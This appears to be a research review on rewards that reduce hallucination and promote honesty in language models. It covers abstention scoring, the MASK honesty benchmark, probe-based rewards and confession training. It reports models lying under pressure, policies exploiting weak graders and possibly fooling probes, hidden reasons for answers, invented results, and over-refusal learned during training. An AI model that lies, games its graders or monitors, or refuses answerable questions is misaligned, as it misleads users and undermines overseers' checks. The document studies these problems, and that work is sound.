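*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* version of the argument, adds an experiment. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered each of 4,326 factual questions twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. This reduced wrong answers for every model but also reduced correct ones, so a developer who compared models by accuracy alone would reject the method. The researchers propose stating the scoring rule in each question, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when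 the penalty is high.

The main objection is that penalties require an ability that language models don't have. The blogger russabbott argues in *"Why language models hallucinate"— according to OpenAI* that these models learn to produce fluent language, not valid statements. Similarly, nobody expects a 3D printer to judge whether the intricate objects it makes will work.

The objection is right about where the errors come from, and the pretraining half of the OpenAI account is largely consistent with it. But to abstain, a model only needs some signal of how likely its own answer is to be wrong, not a general ability to judge truth. The experiment with repeated answers found such a signal in how consistent the answers were. If a model's answers were equally consistent whether right or wrong, abstaining when they disagreed would not selectively remove errors.

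Benchmark scores don't adjust a model's weights, which leaves a gap in the account. OpenAI accepts in its blog post *Why language models hallucinate* that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. Evaluations influence which models and methods developers choose. The arithmetic applies more directly when the same scores are used as a training reward.

### Rewarding only the final answer

Many reasoning models learned from such a reward. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, compared six reasoning models with ordinary counterparts on three hallucination benchmarks and found that the reasoning models hallucinated much more often. They also examined 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 had answered correctly and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had not. Most of R1's errors came from false steps in its reasoning.

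They blame rewards that check only the final answer. They argue, among other things, that a policy that always gives the same wrong answer earns 0 every time, so it receives no signal to change. Their remedy also gives each sentence of the reasoning a score of 1 if supplied evidence entails it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it, and 0 otherwise.

The comparison is weak evidence about the reward itself. Only two of the six reasoning models had gone through large-scale reinforcement learning. The other four had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's output, so their errors could come from imitation.

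Reasoning doesn't have to make a model guess more. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. According to Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5-mini, a later reasoning model, made far fewer errors because it abstained more often, though its accuracy was slightly lower. OpenAI also says that GPT-5 hallucinates less than its predecessors, especially when reasoning. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the reward, because the models differ in many other ways.

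### Two scores or three

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test in *TruthRL*, first posted in September 2025. They trained the same models with each of two rewards. The two-way reward gave 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The three-way reward gave 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer.

Training used questions from CRAG, a benchmark that supplies up to 50 web pages per question. The tests covered CRAG, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. Most Natural Questions items need a single fact, while HotpotQA and MuSiQue items require combining several. Llama-3.3-70B judged the answers against reference answers. The table gives averages over the four sets for Llama-3.1-8B. "Truthfulness" is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones.

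| Documents supplied | Training reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | −16.4 |
| Yes | Two-way | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 4.5 |
| Yes | Three-way | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 25.6 |
| No | None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | −20.9 |
| No | Two-way | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% | −26.7 |
| No | Three-way | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 10.5 |

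With documents, the rate of wrong answers was 28.9 points lower under the three-way reward than under the two-way reward, and the truthfulness score was 21.1 points higher. Both figures are differences in percentage points, although the original abstract gave them as percentages. In relative terms, wrong answers fell by 61%.

The two-way reward almost eliminated abstention. Without documents, it also raised the share of wrong answers by ten points, because the model guessed on questions it had previously declined to answer.

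GRPO produces this result without the policy calculating any odds. Under the three-way reward, an abstention scores 0, so its advantage is positive whenever the group's average is negative. That happens when wrong answers outnumber correct ones, which is the 50% threshold applied to the policy's own attempts. Under the two-way reward, an abstention scores the same as a wrong answer, so it becomes less likely if any answer in the group is right. If none is right, every response gets −1 and the policy learns nothing.

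With documents, the three-way reward lowered the share of correct answers by 7.8 points, and on MuSiQue the model abstained on 69% of questions. The truthfulness score also weights the three outcomes as the three-way reward does, which favours the policy trained on that reward. But even if abstentions were penalised, the averages in the table imply that the two-way policy would rank higher only if each abstention counted as more than 0.57 of a wrong answer.

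Wei and colleagues also changed the score for abstaining. With 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, an abstention score of *a* puts the guessing threshold at (1 + *a*) ÷ 2. The results on CRAG moved in the predicted direction:

| Score for abstaining | Guessing pays above | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
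| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The policy also seems to abstain on the right questions. On a part of CRAG where almost no method found the answers, it abstained 84.5% of the time, while the two-way policy was wrong nearly 100% of the time. This is further evidence that a language model can recognise when it is likely to be wrong.

### Candidate answers and a prior test of knowledge

Some CRAG questions offer candidate answers, as in "Which is larger, A or B?", which encourages guessing. With two options, a random guess earns 0 on average under the three-way reward, the same as abstaining, so the reward doesn't discourage it. Wrong answers still fell from 39.8% before training to 16.5% after.

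Most of this change came from correct answers, which rose from about 50% to 69%, while abstention rose only from 10.7% to 14.6%. Wei and colleagues don't report how the two-way policy did on these questions, so the improvement could have come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the separate score for "I don't know".

They also tried a different reward for questions outside the model's knowledge. Before training, the model answered each question 256 times, and if it never got the answer right, the question counted as outside its knowledge. On those questions, abstaining earned 1 and any other response earned −1. Adding this rule to the two-way reward reduced wrong answers from 47.7% to 38.3%. Adding it to the three-way reward left wrong answers at about 19% and lowered truthfulness from 25.6 to 23.2.

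The researchers attribute this to the test staying fixed while the policy's abilities change. A policy that learns to read the supplied pages better may start to correctly answer a question it previously failed 256 times, but the old label then penalises the correct answer. The three-way reward also makes much of the test unnecessary, because abstention already scores highest when every attempt in a group is wrong, and that comparison uses the current policy.

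A poor grader can train a policy to abstain on almost every question. When simple matching rules replaced the language model that graded answers during training, the policy abstained on about 96% of CRAG questions and answered essentially none correctly, probably because the rules rejected correct answers with unexpected wording. If a grader accepts only 40% of correct answers, a policy that is always right receives an average reward of −0.2, less than it would get by abstaining.

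### Abstaining when the evidence is missing

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, reward a different kind of abstention. Their policy has to decide whether the passages it receives are enough to answer the question, even if it could answer without them. For half of the training examples, they replaced the passages that contained the answer with related but insufficient ones.

The policy either quotes the evidence and answers, or declares the evidence insufficient. It can still offer an answer from memory after that declaration. The reward builds up in stages:

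- A response in the wrong format earns 0.
- A response in the right format with the wrong decision about the evidence earns 0.5.
- Correctly declaring the evidence insufficient earns 1.5.
- Correctly treating it as sufficient earns 1.5 plus a score for how closely the quotation and the answer match the references.

An invented answer to a question without evidence therefore earns one point less than "I don't know". The extra score still favours answering in doubtful cases. If the policy's expected extra score is 1, treating the evidence as sufficient gives a higher expected reward whenever the chance that it is sufficient exceeds one in three.

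On QASPER, which asks questions about research papers, Qwen3-4B correctly abstained on 42.2% of unanswerable questions before training and 74.9% after. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 78.8% to 74.3%. On HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B abstained so often before training that it answered only 27.4% of answerable questions correctly. Training raised that to 88.9%, but correct abstentions fell from 89.2% to 44.6%. Zhao and colleagues trained each configuration once.

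They also tested methods with less balanced incentives. On HotpotQA, a Qwen3-4B model trained with the preference method TrustAlign declined 96.6% of unanswerable questions but got 11.5% of answerable ones right. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with ARENA, whose reward doesn't account for missing evidence, got 87.8% of answerable questions right and never declined an unanswerable one.

GRACE's reward measures the relation between the question and the passages, not whether the answer is true. If the policy correctly declares the evidence insufficient and then answers from memory, nothing checks that answer, so a false one does not lower the reward.

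### Rewarding an accurate statement of confidence

Abstention reduces a policy's uncertainty to a yes-or-no decision. Another approach has the policy give an answer together with a confidence *c* between 0 and 1, and rewards confidence that matches its success rate. Wei and colleagues describe several such methods. In one of them, RLCR, the reward is

reward = *y* − (*c* − *y*)²

where *y* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard way of grading forecasts.

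If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence *c* equals *p*. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, stating 1 earns 0.2, and stating 0 earns nothing. When *c* equals *p*, the average reward is *p*², so the policy also gets more reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

The first term of the formula is essential for this. Another method, Rewarding Doubt, gives a reward of log *c* for a correct answer and log(1 − *c*) for a wrong one. This reward also makes an accurate *c* the best choice, but a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 would earn the maximum. Rewarding Doubt's formula is therefore suitable for training the confidence attached to an answer, but not for training the choice of answer.

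Wei and colleagues object that a policy trained this way always answers, so it still makes false statements about things it doesn't know. Whether these count as hallucinations depends on how the model presents them. "Probably 1908, with 10% confidence" gives the wrong year for Marie Curie's second Nobel Prize, but it doesn't present the year as fact. An application can also hide answers whose confidence is below a threshold it chooses, whereas a fixed abstention reward builds one threshold into the model.

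### Too many refusals, and answers that are partly right

Refusing is easier to learn than a new fact because the same sentence works for every question. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a reward of 1 for a correct short answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than refusing whenever the chance of being right is above 10%. When they trained MiMo-7B, its wrong answers dropped sharply in the first 40 steps, and its correct answers rose substantially only afterwards. Qwen3-4B almost stopped answering SimpleQA questions, as its wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 5.0% and its correct ones from 2.7% to 0.7%.

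Training a model to imitate refusals can also make it refuse questions it could have answered. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, a model trained to copy "I don't know" on questions it couldn't answer abstained on 91.3% of school mathematics problems, although its training questions included no mathematics. It solved 2.4% of the problems, while the untrained model solved 83.0%. The model trained with the three-way reward abstained on 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

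Longer answers don't fit the three categories. "It was in chemistry. I don't know the year" is partly correct and partly an abstention. A biography with forty true claims and two false ones is neither correct nor simply wrong. Kalai and colleagues suggest counting any answer with a falsehood as an error, but acknowledge that the number of falsehoods should matter too.

Wang and colleagues therefore used a separate reward for long answers. The reward is 1 if reference documents support every claim and 0 otherwise, minus up to 0.2 each for faulty formatting and lack of detail. The share of Qwen3-4B's biographies with no unsupported claims rose from 5% to 44%. But this measure counts a refusal as fully correct, and human reviewers found that the trained model refused about 30% of these requests, so refusals could account for most of the gain. The researchers attribute the refusals to caution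 learned on short questions. But if the training reward also treats an answer with no claims as fully supported, refusing to write a biography would score about 0.8, eight times the score for refusing a short question.

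## Rewards for saying what the model believes

Rewarding true answers doesn't necessarily make a model honest. Suppose a model answers "1908" whenever someone neutrally asks for the year of Marie Curie's second Nobel Prize. If a user insists on 1911 and the model agrees only to please them, its answer is true but insincere. A fact-checker would reward that answer and penalise a sincere "1908", as would the reward schemes that score abstention separately. To reward honesty, a grader needs some measure of what the model believes.

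### Three measures of belief

The simplest measure of what a model believes is whether it answers neutral questions consistently. Ren and colleagues use this measure in the MASK benchmark. Scale Labs' *MASK*, the page that hosts the benchmark's leaderboard, gives the example of whether living woolly mammoths can be found in the San Diego Zoo. The model answers this question three times. If its answers agree, it also answers two related questions once each. It counts as holding a belief only if all the answers are consistent with each other.

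A consistency test rules out random guesses, but it can't detect a falsehood that a model repeats everywhere. If training had taught a model to deny some fact in every context, the test would record the denial as the model's belief.

Neutral answers have a different weakness, because a prompt may change what a model believes instead of pressing it to hide a belief. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar et al., 2026) discusses a MASK scenario in which the model plays a spokesperson for a drug company. The company has recalled a painkiller over possible contamination, and a manager wants the spokesperson to talk about faulty packaging. A model that blames the packaging may be lying, or it may hold different beliefs while playing the part.

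The same researchers collected about 200,000 examples of truthful and deceptive answers from eight model families. When GPT-5 reviewed the candidate lies with full information about each case, about 25% of the labels changed. Many of the doubtful cases involved sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's mistaken opinion. A model sometimes changes its answer at random when a user adds an opinion, and the original labels counted some of those changes as deception.

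A probe is a small classifier that estimates some property, such as whether a statement is false, from the model's activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes text) rather than from its answers. Probes learn from labelled examples, and because nobody can label beliefs directly, the labels usually record whether statements are true. A probe may therefore learn any signal that tends to accompany errors. For example, if a model often gets exact dates wrong in biographies of obscure people, a probe could score well by recognising such dates, whatever the model believes about them.

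### What MASK found

MASK has 1,500 scenarios, 500 of them held back from publication. Each pairs a statement known to be true or false with a prompt that gives the tested model a reason to misstate which it is. A language model extracts the position taken in each response, and a program compares the tested model's position under pressure with its belief. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic verdicts on 86.4% of them.

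In the March 2025 results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of scenarios, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Grok 2 in 63.0%. The researchers also asked GPT-4o, outside its assigned role, whether its earlier answers had been truthful. Its replies matched the benchmark's classification in 83.6% of the cases classified as honest or lying.

Newer models do much better. The highest score on the leaderboard, which uses the 500 unpublished scenarios, is 96.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4 scores 95.3% with extended reasoning. These scores are the share of scenarios in which the model didn't lie, so they include evasive answers and cases in which the model had no stable belief. Scale Labs says those two groups make up roughly 25% to 35% of responses. The forum post *Smarter Models Lie Less* objects that a model could raise its score by becoming more evasive or less consistent. In the original results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet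 avoided lying in 73.4% of scenarios, but no model was explicitly honest in more than 46%. Ren and colleagues acknowledge in a post about the benchmark that misleading omissions also count as evasion.

About 27% of the unpublished scenarios have no belief questions. Their prompts supply the relevant fact, as in the painkiller recall, and the benchmark assumes the model believes it.

High honesty scores can also fall in later models. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's published results, Claude Mythos Preview scored 95.4% on MASK. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 was less honest on the public scenarios than the Claude models released since that preview. When its instructions steered it towards a false claim, it was more likely than those models to make the claim, for example by writing that the moon landing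 was faked. Its written reasoning identified that claim as false but described the request as low-harm.

Given that reasoning, a change of belief is unlikely to explain these cases. Some of them may still not count as lies, since a person who requests a conspiracy theory may know that it is false. A single honesty score doesn't cover every situation, because in Anthropic's separate behavioural tests the same model was somewhat more honest than earlier ones and less often claimed to have finished tasks that it had not.

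MASK is a test of honesty, but it also reports an attempt to train Llama-2-13B to be more honest by moving its activations towards those it produces when instructed to be honest. This raised its honesty score by 13.1%, compared with 8.8% from an honesty instruction alone. The method needs no fact-checker because its target is one of the model's own internal states.

### Probes that reward corrections

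Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, made activations the basis of a reinforcement learning reward. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, and they trained Google's Gemma-3-12B on questions that call for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable model, first picked out the checkable claims in sample answers and labelled each one with the help of web search. Four probes learned from Gemini's labels, and the training then worked as follows:

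1. The policy answers a question from memory.
2. One probe locates the claims in the answer, and another estimates how likely each claim is to be a hallucination.
3. For each flagged claim, the policy receives a separate prompt asking it to maintain, retract or correct the claim. It chooses one and writes a suitable passage.
4. A third probe scores retractions and a fourth scores corrections. Both read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as that copy processes the policy's text.
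5. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring passages more likely.

The reward for a retraction or correction is

reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

The original model gives the first two scores, one for whether the passage is readable and one for whether it is on topic. Because the three scores are multiplied, an unreadable passage gets a low reward even if the probe scores it highly.

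A retraction is easier than a correction because it only has to identify the error and express doubt, not supply the right fact. To stop the policy from always retracting, the researchers adjusted the reward during training to keep the ratio of corrections to retractions at about 60 to 40.

Probes are also cheap to run. The researchers spent about $3,800 computing rewards for the first 300 training steps. They estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000 for the same work.

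The headline result, a 58% reduction in hallucinated claims as judged by Gemini, requires the probes to keep running after training. For every claim they flag, the policy writes 32 possible responses. The system checks whether retracting or correcting is more common among them, then picks the response of that kind with the highest probe score and inserts it into the answer before the policy continues writing.

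| Source of the reduction | Share of the original model's hallucinated claims |
|---|---|
| The trained policy makes fewer false claims without any help | 10% |
| It makes fewer false claims after reading its own inserted corrections | 35% |
| Retractions and corrections deal with false claims already made | 13% |
| Total | 58% |

The trained policy by itself therefore hallucinated only 10% less. This improvement in ordinary answers was a side effect, because the reward applied only to retractions and corrections. The largest part of the reduction came from the inserted text. The researchers suspect that having its own corrections in context shifts the policy's probabilities and makes its answers more cautious.

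Without insertion, the reduction was 31%. The untrained model achieved about the same reduction when it had the probes and could insert its own corrections, so much of the benefit doesn't depend on reinforcement learning.

The policy achieved this while saying nearly as much as before, unlike policies trained with the fact-checking rewards that shortened answers or encouraged refusals. Its answers averaged 63.6 checkable claims before training. After training, they averaged 63.4 without inserted corrections and 59.1 with them. Gemini preferred the trained policy's uncorrected answers in 50.9% of 1,000 comparisons.

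The probes caught only 56% of the hallucinated claims that the trained policy made. Of the claims caught, the policy corrected 22%, properly retracted 36% and mishandled 42%. For every 100 hallucinated claims, that works out to 44 undetected, 24 caught but mishandled, 20 properly retracted and 12 corrected.

### Can a policy learn to fool the probe?

Developers also use probes to monitor finished models, and a common objection to training against a probe is that doing so may ruin it for monitoring. If the probe read the policy's own activations, training could reward internal changes that alter the probe's output without improving the text. The policy might keep making false corrections while its activations came to resemble those of a model making true ones.

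The frozen copy blocks this route because the policy can affect the copy's activations only through the words it writes. Prasad and colleagues also found that the probes selected equally good responses whether run on the frozen copy or the trained policy, although the researchers tested this on only one training run. According to Gemini, the share of successful retractions and corrections rose over most of the 360 training steps. If the policy had mainly learned to evade the probes, probe scores would have risen without that improvement.

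But a policy can also exploit a probe through its wording. It might learn that a confident tone or a certain sentence structure raises the score of a wrong correction, much as policies have exploited language models acting as graders. Freezing the copy does not prevent this. The evaluation could also miss some of this exploitation, because Gemini supplied both the probes' training labels and the final verdicts, with largely the same prompts and tools. The researchers audited samples by hand, but they accept that longer training might make evasion easier than learning the intended behaviour.

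Freezing also matters for honesty because the policy's beliefs may diverge from the frozen copy's as the policy learns. The reward then depends on how the original model's activations respond to a claim, even if the policy now believes something else.

The two probes that flag claims read the trained policy's activations, but no reward depends on their scores, so training does not directly reward the policy for evading them. On the trained policy's answers, 85% of the claims they flagged were hallucinated. They could still become less accurate as training changes the policy, and a developer would need outside fact-checks to notice.

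Results from other detectors also suggest caution about new subjects. Hopkins and colleagues trained Gemma-3 models to answer whether they had lied, and measured how well the answers separated lies from truths on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on kinds of lies included in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. These detectors were whole language models, so the result may not carry over to small probes, but it shows that a detector can perform almost perfectly on familiar cases by learning their surface features.

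### A separate reward for confessing

Prasad and colleagues use the reward to improve the answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) adds a separate reward for a second output, called a confession. The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write confessions on request. Each one lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed them, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgments. A grader scores the confession for completeness and accuracy, and this score does not affect the answer's reward.

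A simple calculation shows why the separation matters. Suppose a policy has cheated on a task and received a reward of 1 for it. An honest confession earns another 1. A false denial also earns 1 if it fools the grader, which happens with probability *q*, and 0 if it doesn't. Now compare this with a linked design, in which the policy loses the reward for the task whenever its cheating comes to light:

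| Design | Average total for confessing | Average total for denying |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rewards | 2 | 1 + *q* |
| Linked rewards | 1 | 2*q* |

When a model's confession is rewarded separately from its original answer, confessing is better for the model whenever the grader has any chance of detecting the lie. When the two rewards are linked, denying is better if the grader misses more than half of all lies. OpenAI researchers quoted by Willison (2026) compare confessions to an "anonymous tip line" that lets a model turn itself in and still keep what it gained.

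The reward for the answer also doesn't depend on the confession. If confessing could raise that reward, a policy might learn to break a minor rule in order to confess it.

OpenAI tested the incentive with a weak, easily exploited grader. The policy learned to exploit the grader in its main answers, and their quality fell according to a stronger grader. The weak grader also scored the confessions, but these became more accurate, and by the end of training they reported nearly all the policy's violations. OpenAI suggests this happened because telling the truth with evidence is usually easier than inventing a consistent story. The experiment was small and didn't include a run with linked rewards, so it supports the reasoning about separate rewards but doesn't test it directly.

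Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions without confessing in 4.4% of cases on average. The denominator includes cases with no violation, so the share of violations that went unconfessed must be higher. If the model had broken its instructions in half the cases, it would have failed to confess 8.8% of its violations.

The grader's ability to verify a confession depends on the information it receives. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the counts were wrong, and its confession admitted the failure. A grader can confirm this by counting the words, and it can also compare the list of instructions with the user's request.

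The grader can't see whether the model believed its counts when it wrote them. The problem is greater for factual answers. If a model guesses the year of Curie's prize and then reports that it was sure, a grader without access to the model's internal state can't tell that the report is false. A grader that knows the right year can penalise the model for not reporting an error, but this would also penalise a model that sincerely believed the wrong year. OpenAI says most missed confessions came from this kind of sincere mistake. The grader therefore rewards accurate reports about the answer, and an accurate report is the same as an honest one only when the model knows what it did.

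Hopkins and colleagues describe a case where a model may be unable to detect why it gave an answer. They showed models multiple-choice examples in which a star always marked the right answer, then starred one option in a new question. Models often chose the starred option when it was wrong and justified it with an argument about the subject, without mentioning the star. They may have hidden the real reason for their choice, or they may have had no access to it and made up a plausible one. Training on confessions can't teach a model to report a cause it can't detect.

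Confessions also leave the original answer unchanged, so they protect a user only if someone reads them and acts on them.

### Describing activations in words

A natural language autoencoder describes a model's activations in words without relying on the model's own reports. One model writes a description of an activation, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the higher the describing model's reward. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained such systems on the activations of Qwen3-8B.

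Some of their results concern honesty. They gave Qwen office tasks that were impossible because necessary information was missing, and kept the cases where it invented a result without saying so. Descriptions of its activations sometimes contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggests that Qwen represented the result as invented. When Qwen invented nothing, the descriptions still indicated invention about 1% of the time.

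However, the descriptions often contain false claims. One text was about a Korean language event that offered Cornell gift cards as prizes, but its description mentioned UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The researchers first tried penalising false claims throughout training. The number of false claims fell, but apparently because the descriptions became vaguer. The new description of the same text named no university and mentioned only an "academic event or presentation announcement" in a "likely university setting".

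Penalising false claims only at the end of training worked better. After 500 steps with the ordinary reward, Bazzani and Mossing added 50 steps in which Claude Opus 4.8 also rated each description's accuracy from 1 to 9. This rating accounted for about half of the variation in the reward, and Claude was instructed to give almost no credit for vague statements. The share of correct claims rose substantially, while the average vagueness rating increased only from 3.2 to 3.6. However, the descriptions became less likely to mention concepts that the researchers had inserted into Qwen's activations.

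The accuracy rating can conflict with the purpose of the descriptions. Opus compared the descriptions with the text Qwen had read and several possible continuations, and claims about Qwen's internal state did not affect the reward. If Qwen had misread "Cornell" as "Berkeley", a description that faithfully reflected the misreading would have lost reward for being false.

The reward for rebuilding activations is closer to what an auditor wants, but a policy can exploit that too. It can convey much of Qwen's activation by repeating the text Qwen has just read, without explaining anything. A version given activations from 12 consecutive positions quoted 11.2 consecutive source tokens on average, compared with 2.8 for the basic version. Long training also made the descriptions less useful for some tests, such as identifying when a book was written, even as the rebuilt activations kept improving.

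### Which results concern honesty

The MASK scores and the attempt to train Llama-2 towards its "honest" activations concern honesty, since they measure whether a model contradicts its own stated belief. OpenAI's results concern honesty about a model's conduct, as far as the model understands that conduct. Factuality training for natural language autoencoders made their descriptions more accurate about a text, but the results don't show whether the descriptions better reflected Qwen's beliefs.

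*Features as Rewards* is harder to classify. The 58% figure measures accuracy, because it comes from Gemini's fact-checks. But the probes also revealed information that Gemma didn't express in words. When the researchers used the probes to choose the best of 256 responses, the success rate was nearly 15 percentage points higher than when Gemma rated the responses itself. This gap suggests that a model's activations can contain usable signs of error that its own judgments miss. It doesn't prove that Gemma was concealing what it believed, because the probes had the advantage of learning from Gemini's labels.

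A direct test would be to ask the model neutrally about each claim before training, then look at the claims where its belief and the facts differ. If training had made the model more honest, it would retract true claims it had doubted and keep false ones it had firmly believed, whereas a model that had only become more accurate would do the opposite. Baichuan AI's separate count of "honest errors" was a step toward such a test, but Prasad and colleagues report only whether the final claims were supported.
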